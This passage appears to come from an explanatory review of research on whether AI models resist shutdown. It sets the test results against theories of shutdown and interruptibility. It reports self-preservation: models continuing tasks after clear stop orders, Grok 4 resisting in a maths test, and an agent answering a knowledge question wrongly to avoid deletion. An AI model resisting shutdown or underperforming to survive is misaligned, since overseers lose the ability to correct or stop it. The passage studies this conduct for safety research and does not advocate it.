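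One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of self-preservation from a general one. A model shows the narrow kind if it avoids shutdown because of the task it has just received, and the general kind if training has left it inclined to preserve itself whatever its instructions. The narrow kind is enough to explain the maths test. The distinction matters because a developer who controls the goal in each session can also tell the model that shutdown always comes first, but that instruction wouldn't work against a goal the model had acquired in training.

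The narrow version fits most of the evidence. Models took shortcuts when these were useful, resisted more when work was at stake, and usually stopped when a trusted operator told them to. Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, though. A model that verifies a clear order to stop, then continues because it hasn't submitted its repair, has understood the order and given something else more weight. The knowledge test is the best evidence so far for the general version, because an agent that answers wrongly to avoid deletion is sacrificing its immediate task. The agent could also be playing the role of a machine that fears deletion, which its training text describes many times.

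The power-seeking theorems correctly predicted a pressure toward avoiding shutdown, but they don't predict how often models will resist. Their count of possible goals would suggest that most agents avoid shutdown, yet most models stopped when ordered to. Differences between models from the same company were as large as any effect of the situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted much more often than Claude Opus 5.5, and a count of possible goals can't explain why.

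Thornley's First Theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what it gets as a result of manipulating the shutdown button, not about whether it has manipulated it. This seems to be false for most of these models, since a sentence telling them to allow shutdown changed what they did. That doesn't count against the theorem, which is conditional on the assumption. Thorstad's reply, that a request can change what an agent prefers, describes the typical model fairly well. It fits Grok 4 less well, because in the maths test Grok 4 kept resisting shutdown after instructions that most people would find clear.

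One result tentatively supports the off-switch game. If an agent defers because an order is evidence about the value of its work, it should stop most readily when a message implies that the work is no longer wanted. In *ShutdownMod*'s main tests, the cancellation message had the lowest failure rate in all three settings, even though it didn't include an instruction to stop. It was only a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. The budget warning, which doesn't imply that the work is unwanted, had the highest failure rate on SWE-bench. However, a model that just cared about its task would behave the same way, and nobody has measured whether these models hold anything like the beliefs in the game.

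Utility indifference and the interruptibility theorems did not predict any of this and were not meant to, because these models had no correction term and weren't learning from past interruptions.

Most of the proposals have not been tried in building agents. Cullen and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that many are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on current systems. They counted only three with experimental support: safely interruptible learning algorithms, a transformation of the training environment that follows the same idea as Hudson's design, and their own method of training agents to be neutral about how long they run. The experiments on safe interruptibility used gridworlds, and the other two approaches have been applied to language models only through prompts or multiple-choice questions. Nobody has yet trained a working agent with any of the three and then asked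 it to shut down in the middle of a long task.
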